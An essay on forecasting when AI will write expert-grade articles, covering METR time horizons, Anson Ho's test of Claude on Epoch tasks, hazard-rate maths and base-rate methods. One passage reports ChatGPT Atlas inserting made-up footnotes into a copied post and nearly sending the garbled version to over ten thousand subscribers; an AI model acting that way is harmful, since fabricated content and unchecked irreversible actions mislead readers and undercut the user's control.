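# Forecasting when AI will write expert-grade articles without a trend to extrapolate

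## What is being forecast, and why is there no trend to extend?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when a computer system will first be able to do a piece of work that people do now. For some work, such as programming, researchers have measured successive systems for years, so a forecaster can fit a curve to the measurements and extend it, which is called trend extrapolation. Nobody has such a curve for writing a publishable expert article, so forecasters have to use judgement to estimate when AI will be able to do this.

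The systems in question are language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of writing to continue a given text. A user steers a model by prompting it, which means putting instructions, examples or source material into the text it continues. Prompting doesn't change the model itself, but fine-tuning does, by training it further on chosen examples such as one author's books. Reinforcement learning also changes the model. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind the high grades more common. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

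To forecast when an event will happen, a forecaster gives the chance, for every date, that it will have happened by then. The median date is the one at which that chance reaches 50%. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year (or month), given that it has not happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 20% a year gives a 20% chance after one year, 36% after two and 49% after three, so the median falls just past the third year. A forecaster who thinks the obstacles will take time to clear would use a lower hazard rate at first and have it rise over time.

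The event being forecast also needs a definition. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice of milestone is debatable, but the definition is specific enough that people in 2028 will know what was forecast.

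### Four meanings of "expert-grade"

For articles, "as good as an expert" can mean at least four things. Readers might prefer the machine's article to an expert's (the preference standard). They might be unable to tell the two apart (the indistinguishability standard). An expert author might be willing to use the machine's draft after giving it the kind of light comments they would give a colleague's draft (the light-comments standard). Or a good outlet might publish the piece for its content rather than as a curiosity about AI (the outlet standard).

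A text can meet one of these standards and fail another. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) disclose that GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus did the primary drafting of their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, while human researchers gave direction, reviewed, checked facts and revised. RAND, the American policy research organisation, published the report as research, so it meets the outlet standard, at least if one counts a text that people also revised. It falls far short of the light-comments standard, because Sarma and colleagues describe "numerous iterations" and thank twenty people for their feedback, in addition to the editors and quality reviewers.

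A model can meet the preference standard by so wide a margin that it fails the indistinguishability standard. If readers preferred the machine's article to the expert's nine times in ten, a judge who knew this could identify the machine's article nine times in ten by naming the one they thought better.

The light-comments standard is probably the hardest of the four to meet for factual work, because authors have to check the numbers in a piece that carries their name, while readers who rate it in ten minutes mostly don't check them. Two forecasters could agree on everything about AI and still give dates years apart if one used readers' judgments as the standard and the other used an author's.

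All four standards also refer to human experts, who now write with AI. If a forecaster asks only when AI articles will be as good as human ones, the human articles in the comparison improve with every new model. An AI working alone would have to beat a person using the same AI for research, drafting and editing, so it could trail indefinitely even if its articles got better every year. Readers' standards rise too, because someone who can get a competent explainer from a chatbot in a minute stops thinking of one as worth publishing.

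The remedy is to fix the human standard to a year, for example "as good as human blog posts of 2020", which predate ChatGPT. Then only the AI side of the comparison changes over time. This is a little awkward to test, because models may have seen the actual 2020 posts in training, so the test would probably need new articles, commissioned from authors who agree to work without AI. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, similarly recommends that any human baseline specify who the people were, how expert they were, and what tools and how much time they had.

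### What a usable trend needs

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs results from successive models on the same task, or on tasks of the same kind, measured the same way and often enough to show a direction. The forecaster also needs a score at which the task counts as done, because without one the trend can't be used to predict a date.

Ordinary benchmarks supply these things only briefly. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release: the best models score near the top, so the test can no longer separate them. A test for the models of 2019 is useless for those of 2025. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* gives the example of GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which writes complex programs in one go.

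A subtler problem is that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*. Judging whether progress is fast or slowing requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores lack this property. A rise from 50% to 60% might be a small gain in real ability and a rise from 80% to 90% an enormous one, or the reverse.

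METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a way round part of this by using human working time as the yardstick. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The procedure, as set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, starts with skilled people, who attempt the tasks while METR records how long they take when they succeed. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them automatically. METR then runs each AI model on every task six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

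$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is one half. A horizon of two hours says nothing about how long the model itself works; it means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours.

This measure gives a trend line across very different generations of model. In its January 2026 table, METR (2026) put the horizon at under 4 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

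A working week of 40 hours is 7.5 times as long as Opus 4.5's horizon, or nearly three doublings away. Counting from that model's release in November 2025, the horizon would reach a week in August 2026 if it doubles every 89 days, and in June 2027 if it doubles every 196 days. This method narrows a vague question to which doubling rate to believe, and here the two rates give dates ten months apart.

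### Where the software trend becomes hard to read

Since 8 May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. This is because only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January suite would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and the other times are estimates. When a model solves almost everything in the suite, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and where it crosses depends on a handful of failures. The uncertainty was already wide for Opus 4.5, with an estimate of 320 minutes and an interval from 170 to 729.

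Changing the tasks also changes the trend line. When METR brought in the January suite, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. METR says this is probably because the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

METR has since extended the range with a new suite that includes tasks that take people far longer. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing reporting by The Information, says that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is much closer to the 89-day rate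 than to the 196-day one, although the set of tasks has changed again.

The update also included work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse on it. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the problem also affects ordinary technical work. Tasks that a machine can mark are cleaner than real ones, and Naam finds that data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the extrapolated curves, and that the gap is growing.

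Even this record, the best forecasters have, is thin. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones, found that the public evidence would not support a forecast, and published an audit of the evidence instead. The audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. An obvious design would relate each model's training compute to the length of task it can complete, then project compute forward, but only seven of the 62 systems have both numbers. Nineteen of the 27 closed models have no estimate of training compute, and none of the 35 open-weight models has a METR horizon.

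The audit also depends heavily on METR's programme, which produced 52 of its 71 quantitative findings, so a flaw in METR's tasks would affect nearly three quarters of the evidence. When Costa compared seven models on METR's old and new suites, the gaps between them were about a fifth larger on the new one, so two models five doublings apart on the old suite would be about six apart on the new. Because the comparison covers only seven models, the true increase could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The audit is a single-author preprint and covers a selected sample, so its percentages may not hold for all AI evaluation. Costa concludes that a dated forecast is always a claim about one version of a measuring instrument, but does not conclude that forecasting is impossible.

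### Why articles have no such line

A newsletter article might take its author two or three days and the horizon on METR's scale has reached a week, but METR warns against concluding from such comparisons that models can already do the work. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and it found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged their output as a whole than when a program scored it. Its tasks are also self-contained, so that a newcomer with the instructions can do them, whereas an author draws on years of knowledge about a subject, an outlet and its readers.

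Kelly Hong tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, in a report dated 17 November 2026 and listed in Epoch's *Our latest work*. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capability.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels. Article writing may well have its own curve, lower than the one for software and climbing at a similar pace. But nobody can plot a point on that curve without a rule for which articles pass, and article writing doesn't meet the conditions for a measurable trend. Articles differ in subject, audience and purpose, so the task changes from one trial to the next. The time a person takes to write an article doesn't measure its quality, which only judges can assess, and they disagree. Repeating the test next year with other judges would mix changes in the models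 with changes in the judging. The level that counts as success also depends on which of the four standards the forecaster has in mind, and the forecaster may not have picked one.

The lack of a marking rule makes models harder to train as well as to measure. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. So a forecaster can't safely assume that AI will improve at writing as fast as it has at coding.

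In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, could use METR's trend line to forecast a software task but saw no clear trend to extrapolate for an article. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), he turned instead to what he calls "vibes-based forecasting".

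## How did one researcher forecast when AI would write his articles?

Ho tried to get AI to do his work before he forecast when it could. He thinks that benchmarks mostly cover tasks clean enough for a computer to mark, and that even a realistic and expensive one such as OpenAI's GDPval is therefore a poor guide to when AI will take over real jobs. For a post that Epoch AI published on 6 February 2026, he picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them his own, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI system to do it. He favoured tasks he expected to be hard for the systems. He then estimated when AI would do each task well enough that he would use the result.

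The three tasks were to write an article for Epoch's newsletter, to rebuild the web page where readers can run a complicated economic model, and to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and Substack.

### The article

For the writing task, Ho asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own version of an article he had already published about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The article summarised a forecasting survey run by AI Digest, and Ho gave Claude the survey's questions, their outcomes and all the results. He also gave it links to several recent issues of the newsletter so that it could pick up the style, and told it not to open any others because they included the published article.

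This setup took away a good part of an author's job. Ho had picked the subject, AI Digest had gathered the data, and Epoch had already judged the topic worth an article. Claude still had to work out what the results showed, explain them to readers, draw the graphs and get the facts right.

The first draft had no graphs or links to sources, and it left out some of the survey's questions. Ho found the prose a little stiff and the order odd, with the description of who had taken the survey near the end. The reasoning was also thin. To explain why forecasters had underestimated progress on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, Claude suggested that cybersecurity tests had received less public attention than coding or mathematics tests, so forecasters may have had a worse sense of how fast models were improving. This could be true, but Ho could find no justification for it.

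Ho thought it unfair to stop there, because his own drafts usually get many comments from other people. He gave Claude two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, each one or two sentences long. Claude added the graphs and links, but the graphs had new problems, such as text in the wrong part of a chart, which a person would normally fix over several rounds of small adjustments. The article still had stilted prose and many inaccuracies, and Claude still left terms unexplained or explained them in ways Ho didn't like.

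Ho says the result "wasn't unreadable", but even after forty comments he couldn't trust it, and it had so many small errors that he would rather have rewritten the article from scratch. An author has to check every sentence to find small errors scattered through a readable draft, because a wrong sentence, like the one about Cybench, can read as smoothly as a correct one.

Ho's test uses the previous section's light-comments standard, though forty comments is more than many authors would call light. He words the requirement in two ways but gives the same numbers for both. In the table of forecasts, the article has to be good enough for him to want to use it after two rounds of comments from Epoch staff. In the text, he gives the chance that AI will be "better at writing these posts than me". The second requirement is probably harder to meet, since an author might use a draft slightly worse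 than his own if it saved him two days. AI could meet the first a year or more earlier.

### The two tasks with a trend

The economic model, GATE, simulates how AI automation might affect growth. It has more than forty parameters and is numerically unstable. Ho gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the paper and the original web page, along with descriptions of the graphs and the range of each parameter. Claude Code quickly produced a working page, but many of its predictions were far from GATE's. For example, it showed growth in world output starting at 5 to 6% a year, falling to 3% as automation advanced, and climbing back to 5 to 6% around full automation. The page also lacked features, including the mode for comparing two sets of parameters.

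This is a well-defined software task, so Ho could use METR's time horizons. He put the current horizon at about six hours and expected it to double twice a year, so it would reach "roughly one day" by December. He guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days, so he thought success by December was possible but less likely than not. He then lowered his estimate to 10%, because the model's equations are fiddly to solve and some bugs would only show up once many people had tried the page. His median forecast for success was late 2027 or early 2028.

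The trend may support a higher probability than the 10% Ho gave. Two doublings from six hours make 24 hours, which is three eight-hour working days because METR counts human working time. That is close to the several days Ho thinks the task would take a person. On this reading, the trend alone would put the chance that AI could do the task by December not far below one half. Most of the gap between that and 10% comes from Ho's judgement about this particular task.

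Moving a finished article between websites takes Ho about two hours and no thought, but the AI systems did worst at this task. Claude, working through a browser extension, could not copy and paste the whole document. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in AI agent (a model that operates software by itself), copied the main text to Substack but added made-up footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

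For this task Ho cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to work by looking at a screen, although they grow at about the same rate. That would cut a five-hour horizon to between 3 and 7.5 minutes. Reaching two hours from there takes 4 to 5.3 doublings, which at two doublings a year would happen between February and October 2028. Ho doesn't show this calculation, which uses figures he quotes, but his median of mid-2028 falls in the middle of the range. He gave a 10% chance that an agent could do the task by the end of 2026, probably very slowly.

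Ho also has doubts about trend lines. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), he and two colleagues write that extending a trend line works surprisingly well for forecasting AI, but that the lines follow what is easy to measure more than what forecasters care about. Still, he had a starting level and a rate of progress for the web page and the copying task, but neither for the article.

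Ho was most pessimistic about the article, with a 5% chance by the end of 2026 and a median around late 2028 or early 2029. This is odd because he finds writing such an article a lot easier than building the economic model's web page. He suggests that this may be a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that AI is often good at what people find hard and bad at what they find easy. It is also odd because he rates the systems' current performance on the article highest of the three tasks, calling them "okay" at writing articles and "very bad" at publishing them. The late date therefore comes from how slowly Ho expects the remaining faults to disappear, rather than from how far Claude fell short in February.

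His case for fast progress is that AI writing has improved a lot in a few years, that AI companies have worked on it (he cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5), and that more people are building writing benchmarks. Much of what held Claude back was also data analysis, graphs and not knowing his preferences, and he expects better coding and models that keep learning after release to help. His case for slow progress is that companies earn more from fields such as coding and finance, and that good writing is hard to measure and so hard to train for. He found the case for slow progress more compelling.

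### What the two numbers imply

Ho doesn't explain how he got from these reasons to 5% and 50%, and he gives no other points on the curve. This subsection calculates what those two numbers imply, but Ho doesn't make these claims himself.

Measure time in years from 6 February 2026. The end of 2026 is then at 0.9, and 1 January 2029, a fair reading of "late 2028 or early 2029", is at 2.9. Suppose first that the hazard rate stays constant within each period. With a constant rate *r*, the chance that the event still hasn't happened after *t* years is $e^{-rt}$. This chance is 0.95 at the end of 2026, so the rate for 2026 is

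$$r_1 = \frac{-\ln 0.95}{0.9} = \frac{0.0513}{0.9} \approx 0.057 \text{ a year}$$

Over the next two years the chance that it hasn't happened falls from 0.95 to 0.50, which gives

$$r_2 = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.50)}{2.0} = \frac{0.642}{2.0} \approx 0.32 \text{ a year}$$

These are continuous rates, which are a little higher than the corresponding yearly chances. A rate of 0.057 means a chance of about 5.5% over a full year, and a rate of 0.32 means about 27%. By Ho's numbers, if AI has not written the article by the end of 2026, it has a 47% chance (45 out of 95) of doing so in 2027 or 2028.

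So the forecast has the yearly rate rising more than fivefold. If it stayed at 0.057, the median would come after

$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.057} \approx 12.2 \text{ years}$$

which is spring 2038. The two medians are nine years apart, and the whole difference comes from Ho's belief that AI will get closer to the standard over time. Someone who agreed with his 5% but thought the obstacles would stay as they are would have to give a date in the late 2030s.

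A jump from one rate to another on New Year's Day 2027 is artificial, since Ho presumably expects his chances to rise gradually. A common way to model a steadily changing rate is the Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. The chance that the event has happened by time *t* is

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

where λ sets the timescale and *k* the shape. If *k* is 1 the hazard rate is constant, and if *k* is above 1 the rate rises. Two points are enough to fix both parameters. Rearranging the formula gives $(t/\lambda)^k = -\ln(1-F)$, which is 0.0513 at *t* = 0.9 and 0.693 at *t* = 2.9. Dividing the second by the first removes λ:

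$$k = \frac{\ln(0.693/0.0513)}{\ln(2.9/0.9)} = \frac{2.60}{1.17} \approx 2.2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.9}{0.693^{1/k}} \approx 3.4 \text{ years}$$

With these values the hazard rate rises smoothly, from about 0.13 a year at the end of 2026 to about 0.53 at the start of 2029. The table compares the dates from this curve with those from the two constant rates, assuming the second rate continues after 2029.

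| Chance that it has happened | Weibull curve | Two constant rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Ho's figure) | end of 2026 | end of 2026 |
| 10% | May 2027 | March 2027 |
| 25% | January 2028 | September 2027 |
| 50% (Ho's figure) | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| 75% | January 2030 | February 2031 |
| 90% | January 2031 | January 2034 |

Both curves pass through Ho's two points and stay within a few months of each other up to 2029, but they reach 90% three years apart. We can therefore learn a fair amount from Ho's forecast about the period to 2029, but very little about how long the wait could be if AI misses that date. Estimating when the event is nearly certain requires an assumption that Ho never made.

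The inputs are also less precise than the outputs suggest. The second rate is 0.37 if "late 2028 or early 2029" means October 2028, and 0.29 if it means the end of March 2029. If Ho's 5% is a rough guess that could as easily have been 3% or 7%, the Weibull curve could reach 90% in August 2030 or July 2031, respectively. These changes matter less than the choice of curve.

He was more cautious about writing than about the other two tasks. The same calculation gives a rate of about 0.12 a year in 2026 for both the web page and the copying task, twice the rate for the article. After 2026, it is about 0.59 a year for the web page, if we take its median as the start of 2028, and about 0.39 for the copying task.

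### How much weight the test can bear

Ho tested one model on one article, and he was the only judge. He knew Claude had written the draft and could compare it with his own published version. This may have made him stricter than a reader new to the text, but he also knew the data and could catch errors such a reader would miss. Another author might have accepted the same draft after heavier edits, or given up on it after the first round.

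AI would probably have done better if Ho had spent more time on the test. He says he could have done much more to improve the results but wanted to reflect how he really uses AI at work, and that other people may be better at getting good results from these systems. With a few more hours, he could have given Claude a written guide to his preferences or asked it to check each claim against the survey data. Opus 4.5 was also not the newest model by then, since Ho's post mentions its successor, Opus 4.6.

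Other features of the test favoured the AI. Ho supplied the idea and the data, and he says his dates would be a bit later for more complex articles that need new ideas. He also relied only on an instruction to keep Claude from using the published article, and admits there was probably a smarter way to do it. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because a model that had copied the original would be unlikely to have left out the graphs.

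The test is decent evidence that in early 2026 a capable author making an ordinary effort could not get a usable article of this kind from AI. It's much weaker evidence about 2029, because a single trial can't show how quickly AI is improving at the task. Ho's median is therefore based on his general sense of how quickly AI improves and his reasons for thinking that writing will lag.

Ho also doesn't think AI will have taken his job by early 2029. When AI takes over one task, he expects his work to shift to whatever it still can't do, and he warns that people who treat a job as a single task will forecast its automation too early. Something similar happened on a small scale in his test, when Claude added graphs that its first draft had lacked and those graphs needed corrections.

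Ho suggested that people in other fields try the same exercise and regularly check how much AI has improved. He doesn't appear to have published a repeat of his own. There is none among the ten pieces dated April to October 2026 on Epoch AI's *Anson Ho* page, in Epoch AI's newsletter archive from August to early October, or in its list of work from November to 3 December.

The nearest thing is a series that Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham began on 8 October 2026 with *Can AI automate Epoch?*, listed on Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* page. They give AI models realistic, open-ended tasks from Epoch's own work, and people grade the results against Epoch's standards. They found that the best models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail at the more open-ended parts. That fits Ho's results, as do the failures in Hong's November report. But the summaries of the two reports don't mention writing an article,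 and Ho's forecast depends on whether he would use an AI-written one.

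## What can a forecaster use in place of a trend?

Ho weighed his reasons in his head and wrote down two probabilities. A forecaster without a trend who wants to show more of the reasoning can start from how long people have already waited, how similar cases turned out, or how much computing power and data the task should in principle need. These methods give different estimates for articles.

### The time already waited

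The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}$$

after *S* successes in *T* trials. This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For something that has never happened, *S* is zero and the chance is 1/(*T* + 2), which shrinks with every failure but never reaches zero.

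To apply the rule to events in time, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial, and the answer changes with that decision. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. A colleague who treats it as ten yearly trials gets 11/21, or 52%. Cutting time into ever smaller pieces brings the answer down to one half, and Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit. After *n* years without success, the chance of success within *m* more years is then

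$$P = \frac{m}{n+m}$$

in whatever unit one measures time. The median wait is always as long as the wait so far, because *P* reaches one half when *m* equals *n*.

To use this for articles, we need a start date for the wait. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020 and could write passable prose at some length. ChatGPT, released at the end of November 2022, gave most working writers access to such a system. The table shows the time to 6 February 2026, the date of Ho's post, from each of these releases and from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research is usually said to have begun.

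| Start of the wait | Years waited | Chance by end of 2026 | Chance by January 2029 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop | 69.6 | 1% | 4% | 2095 |
| GPT-3 | 5.7 | 14% | 34% | October 2031 |
| ChatGPT | 3.2 | 22% | 48% | April 2029 |
| Ho's forecast | | 5% | 50% | around January 2029 |

The start date matters a lot. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends picking several plausible start dates and averaging the results. I would leave the 1956 row out of the average because nobody then was close to building a machine that could write a newsletter. Averaging the GPT-3 and ChatGPT rows gives an 18% chance by the end of 2026 and a 41% chance by January 2029.

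Counted from ChatGPT's release, the rule almost exactly matches Ho's figure for 2029, but this is a coincidence, because no single start date reproduces both of his numbers. The wait would have to have begun around the start of 2009 to give 5% by the end of 2026, and in March 2023 to give 50% by January 2029. Under the rule, the hazard rate is 1/(*n* + *m*), which falls as the wait goes on because each year without a usable article is a reason to think the task is hard, whereas Ho's hazard rate rises more than fivefold. If no usable article appears by the end of 2026, the rule counted from ChatGPT's release gives a 33% chance of one in the next two years, while Ho's numbers imply 47%.

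The rule ignores how good the drafts are, so it would give the same probability whether Claude's article was gibberish or fell just short of expert grade. It also assumes that the chance, although unknown, is the same every year. A reader of the LessWrong post objects that technology improves, so later years should have better chances than earlier ones.

### A better guess about the first year

Laplace's rule also has an absurd starting point. It puts the chance of success at 50% before any trials, so someone who applied it year by year when AI research began would have been 91% confident of seeing artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), which defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person for no more money, points out this problem and proposes a fix. Sevilla and Erdil's recommended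 version of the rule has a milder form of the same fault, and they warn that it will do badly when we have reason to expect a long wait and have only watched for a short time.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a "first-trial probability", which the forecaster chooses by asking how often projects of this kind succeed in their first year. If that probability is 1/*N*, and the forecaster keeps Laplace's single imaginary success, the chance of success within *m* more years after *n* failures works out as

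$$P = \frac{m}{N+n+m-1}$$

Laplace's rule is the case *N* = 2. Davidson counts 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 and estimates the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036. That chance is 16/81, or about 20%, with *N* = 2, and 16/379, or about 4%, with his preferred *N* of 300.

Suppose someone in 2020 had given AI a 10% chance of writing an expert-grade article within a year. That figure is my illustration, not Davidson's, and many people would have gone lower. Counting from GPT-3, the formula gives about 6% by the end of 2026 and 16% by January 2029. Counting from ChatGPT, it gives 7% and 19%. The start date now matters much less. The 2026 figures are close to Ho's, but the 2029 figures are far below his, so a forecaster who accepts the correction and still predicts 50% by 2029 has to explain why the chances will improve.

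Davidson tries to account for growing effort by defining a trial by the number of researcher-years spent, or by the growth in computing power, instead of by the calendar. His central first-trial estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. The last two are higher because both inputs were growing fast, so a disproportionate number of trials would fall in the years just ahead. His overall estimate, which mixes these versions, is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

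Davidson says one weakness of his framework is that its near-term predictions are too high, because it leaves out the evidence that current systems are far from AGI. For articles, the missing evidence points in both directions. No machine could have written a draft like Claude's in 2019, but the draft still wasn't usable.

There is some evidence on whether a long wait predicts a longer one. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled them. The time to a proof fits an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. This implies a constant hazard rate, so a conjecture that has stood for a century is about as likely to be settled next year as one that has stood for a decade. If a long wait were a sign of a hard problem, the older conjecture would be less likely to be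 settled, although AI Impacts warns that biases in which conjectures people remember probably distort the data. The blog Measure is unceasing (2023) set up a more direct test, planning to count how many open conjectures mathematicians have resolved after three, five and ten years. If the count falls outside the 99% interval from Laplace's rule, the blogger will trust the rule less in arbitrary domains.

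### Similar cases

The conjectures are an example of a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to supply a starting probability. With a good reference class, a forecaster doesn't have to estimate the rate of success only from how long the wait has been. In Davidson's procedure for choosing the first-trial probability, the forecaster lists classes that might be relevant, works out the probability each one implies, and weights them by relevance. In his example, which uses made-up data, a quarter of hard computer science problems are solved within 20 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/61.

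Nobody has a table of how long writing-like tasks took to automate, so the reference class for articles is only a handful of analogies. People usually use whichever analogy comes to mind first. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a more orderly method. Experts list the analogies they can think of, rate how similar each is to the case being forecast, and match each analogy's outcome to a possible outcome of that case. An administrator then derives the forecast from those answers, so the experts can't adjust it.

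Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on eight conflict situations, in which experts had to predict what the parties would decide. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, barely better than the 28% that INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* gives for guessing in its account of a related study by the same two researchers. Structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together didn't improve accuracy.

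This result is encouraging but only loosely relevant. The experts were choosing among possible decisions, whereas a forecaster of AI articles has to put probabilities on dates. The 60% also comes from a subset of experts who knew more about cases like these, so their knowledge may explain some of the gain. I still expect the forecaster to get the main benefit, which is having to look at more than one precedent.

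A forecaster can look at how long AI took to improve at other tasks, and four examples come up often. Chess programs could play a full game by the late 1950s, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Researchers first demonstrated machine translation in public in 1954. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news stories, but other researchers then found that translators who saw whole documents, rather than single sentences, still preferred the human version. Exam essays took only four years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to chatbots that could pass many written exams by 2023. By METR's measure, AI went from completing coding tasks that take people minutes to ones that take hours in under three years.

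| Case | How it resembles an article | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | AI has to match a skilled person | A computer can tell who won |
| Translation | Fluent text can hide errors that only an expert will find | The original fixes what to say |
| Exam essays | The same kind of system writes free prose | The examiner sets the question and gives each answer a few minutes |
| Code | The same kind of system, with long tasks made of many steps | Running the program exposes many errors |

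A forecaster can choose among the four past cases by asking what went wrong in the case at hand. In Ho's test, the problem was small errors scattered through readable prose. Machine translation had that problem for years, and the 2018 dispute was about whether sentences that each looked fine added up to a document a professional would accept. Translation therefore seems to me the closest match, followed by exam essays because the technology is the same. We can learn little from chess, since its programs won by searching through positions and nobody had to judge the result.

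With so few cases, a probability based on this method is fragile. Suppose we ask whether machines satisfied the usual judges in each case within three years of first doing the whole task badly, which is roughly the gap between Ho's test and his median. Say the answers are no for chess and translation, and yes for exam essays and code. If a forecaster scores the similarity of chess, translation, exam essays and code to articles at 1, 5, 4 and 3, the weighted share of yeses is 7 out of 13, or 54%. But the answer for translation depends on counting from 1954. Someone who counts from 2016, when Google moved its translation service to neural networks, might fairly answer yes, which would raise the share to 12 out of 13, or 92%. I chose the scores only for illustration, but any scores would be open to the same objection.

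The choice of cases also biases the answer. People remember chess, translation, essays and code partly because machines eventually did them well, or nearly so. A fair list would include tasks that machines still can't do well, and count each as taking at least as long as it has so far. AI Impacts did this for mathematical conjectures with a Kaplan-Meier estimator, the method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Writing the list before looking up how long each case took would also help.

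In their RAND review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues consider historical analogies of limited value for AGI because nothing like it has happened before. The objection is weaker for articles, because AI has learned other kinds of skilled work before, even though an AI that can write a good article would be new.

### What the task needs in principle

A third approach is to set aside AI's record and estimate how hard the task ought to be. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued for it in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (March 2025). He accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for predicting the rate of progress on tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence. But he thinks it fails for tasks that AI does very badly or can't do at all, and that most of the future economic gains will come from those tasks.

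His evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be like current AI but better. Frey and Osborne wrote in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers would do well where a programmer could specify the problem in advance. Deep learning then produced systems that did many tasks without anyone writing out the steps. A few years later, a group of economists described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, shortly before it began to generate text and images. Erdil also reprints a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics, question answering, reading comprehension or image generation.

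For tasks beyond current AI, Erdil starts from the fact that the human brain can do them. A neural network should then be able to do any cognitive task a person can, he argues, given four things:

- computing power of about 10¹⁵ operations a second while it runs, which is roughly what the brain performs;
- about 10²⁴ operations of training, because a person lives for around a billion (10⁹) seconds by the age of 30;
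- as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime of learning;
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because it has to fit in the genome, and must take far less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find, a limit he derives from the physics of how much useful computation evolution could have done.

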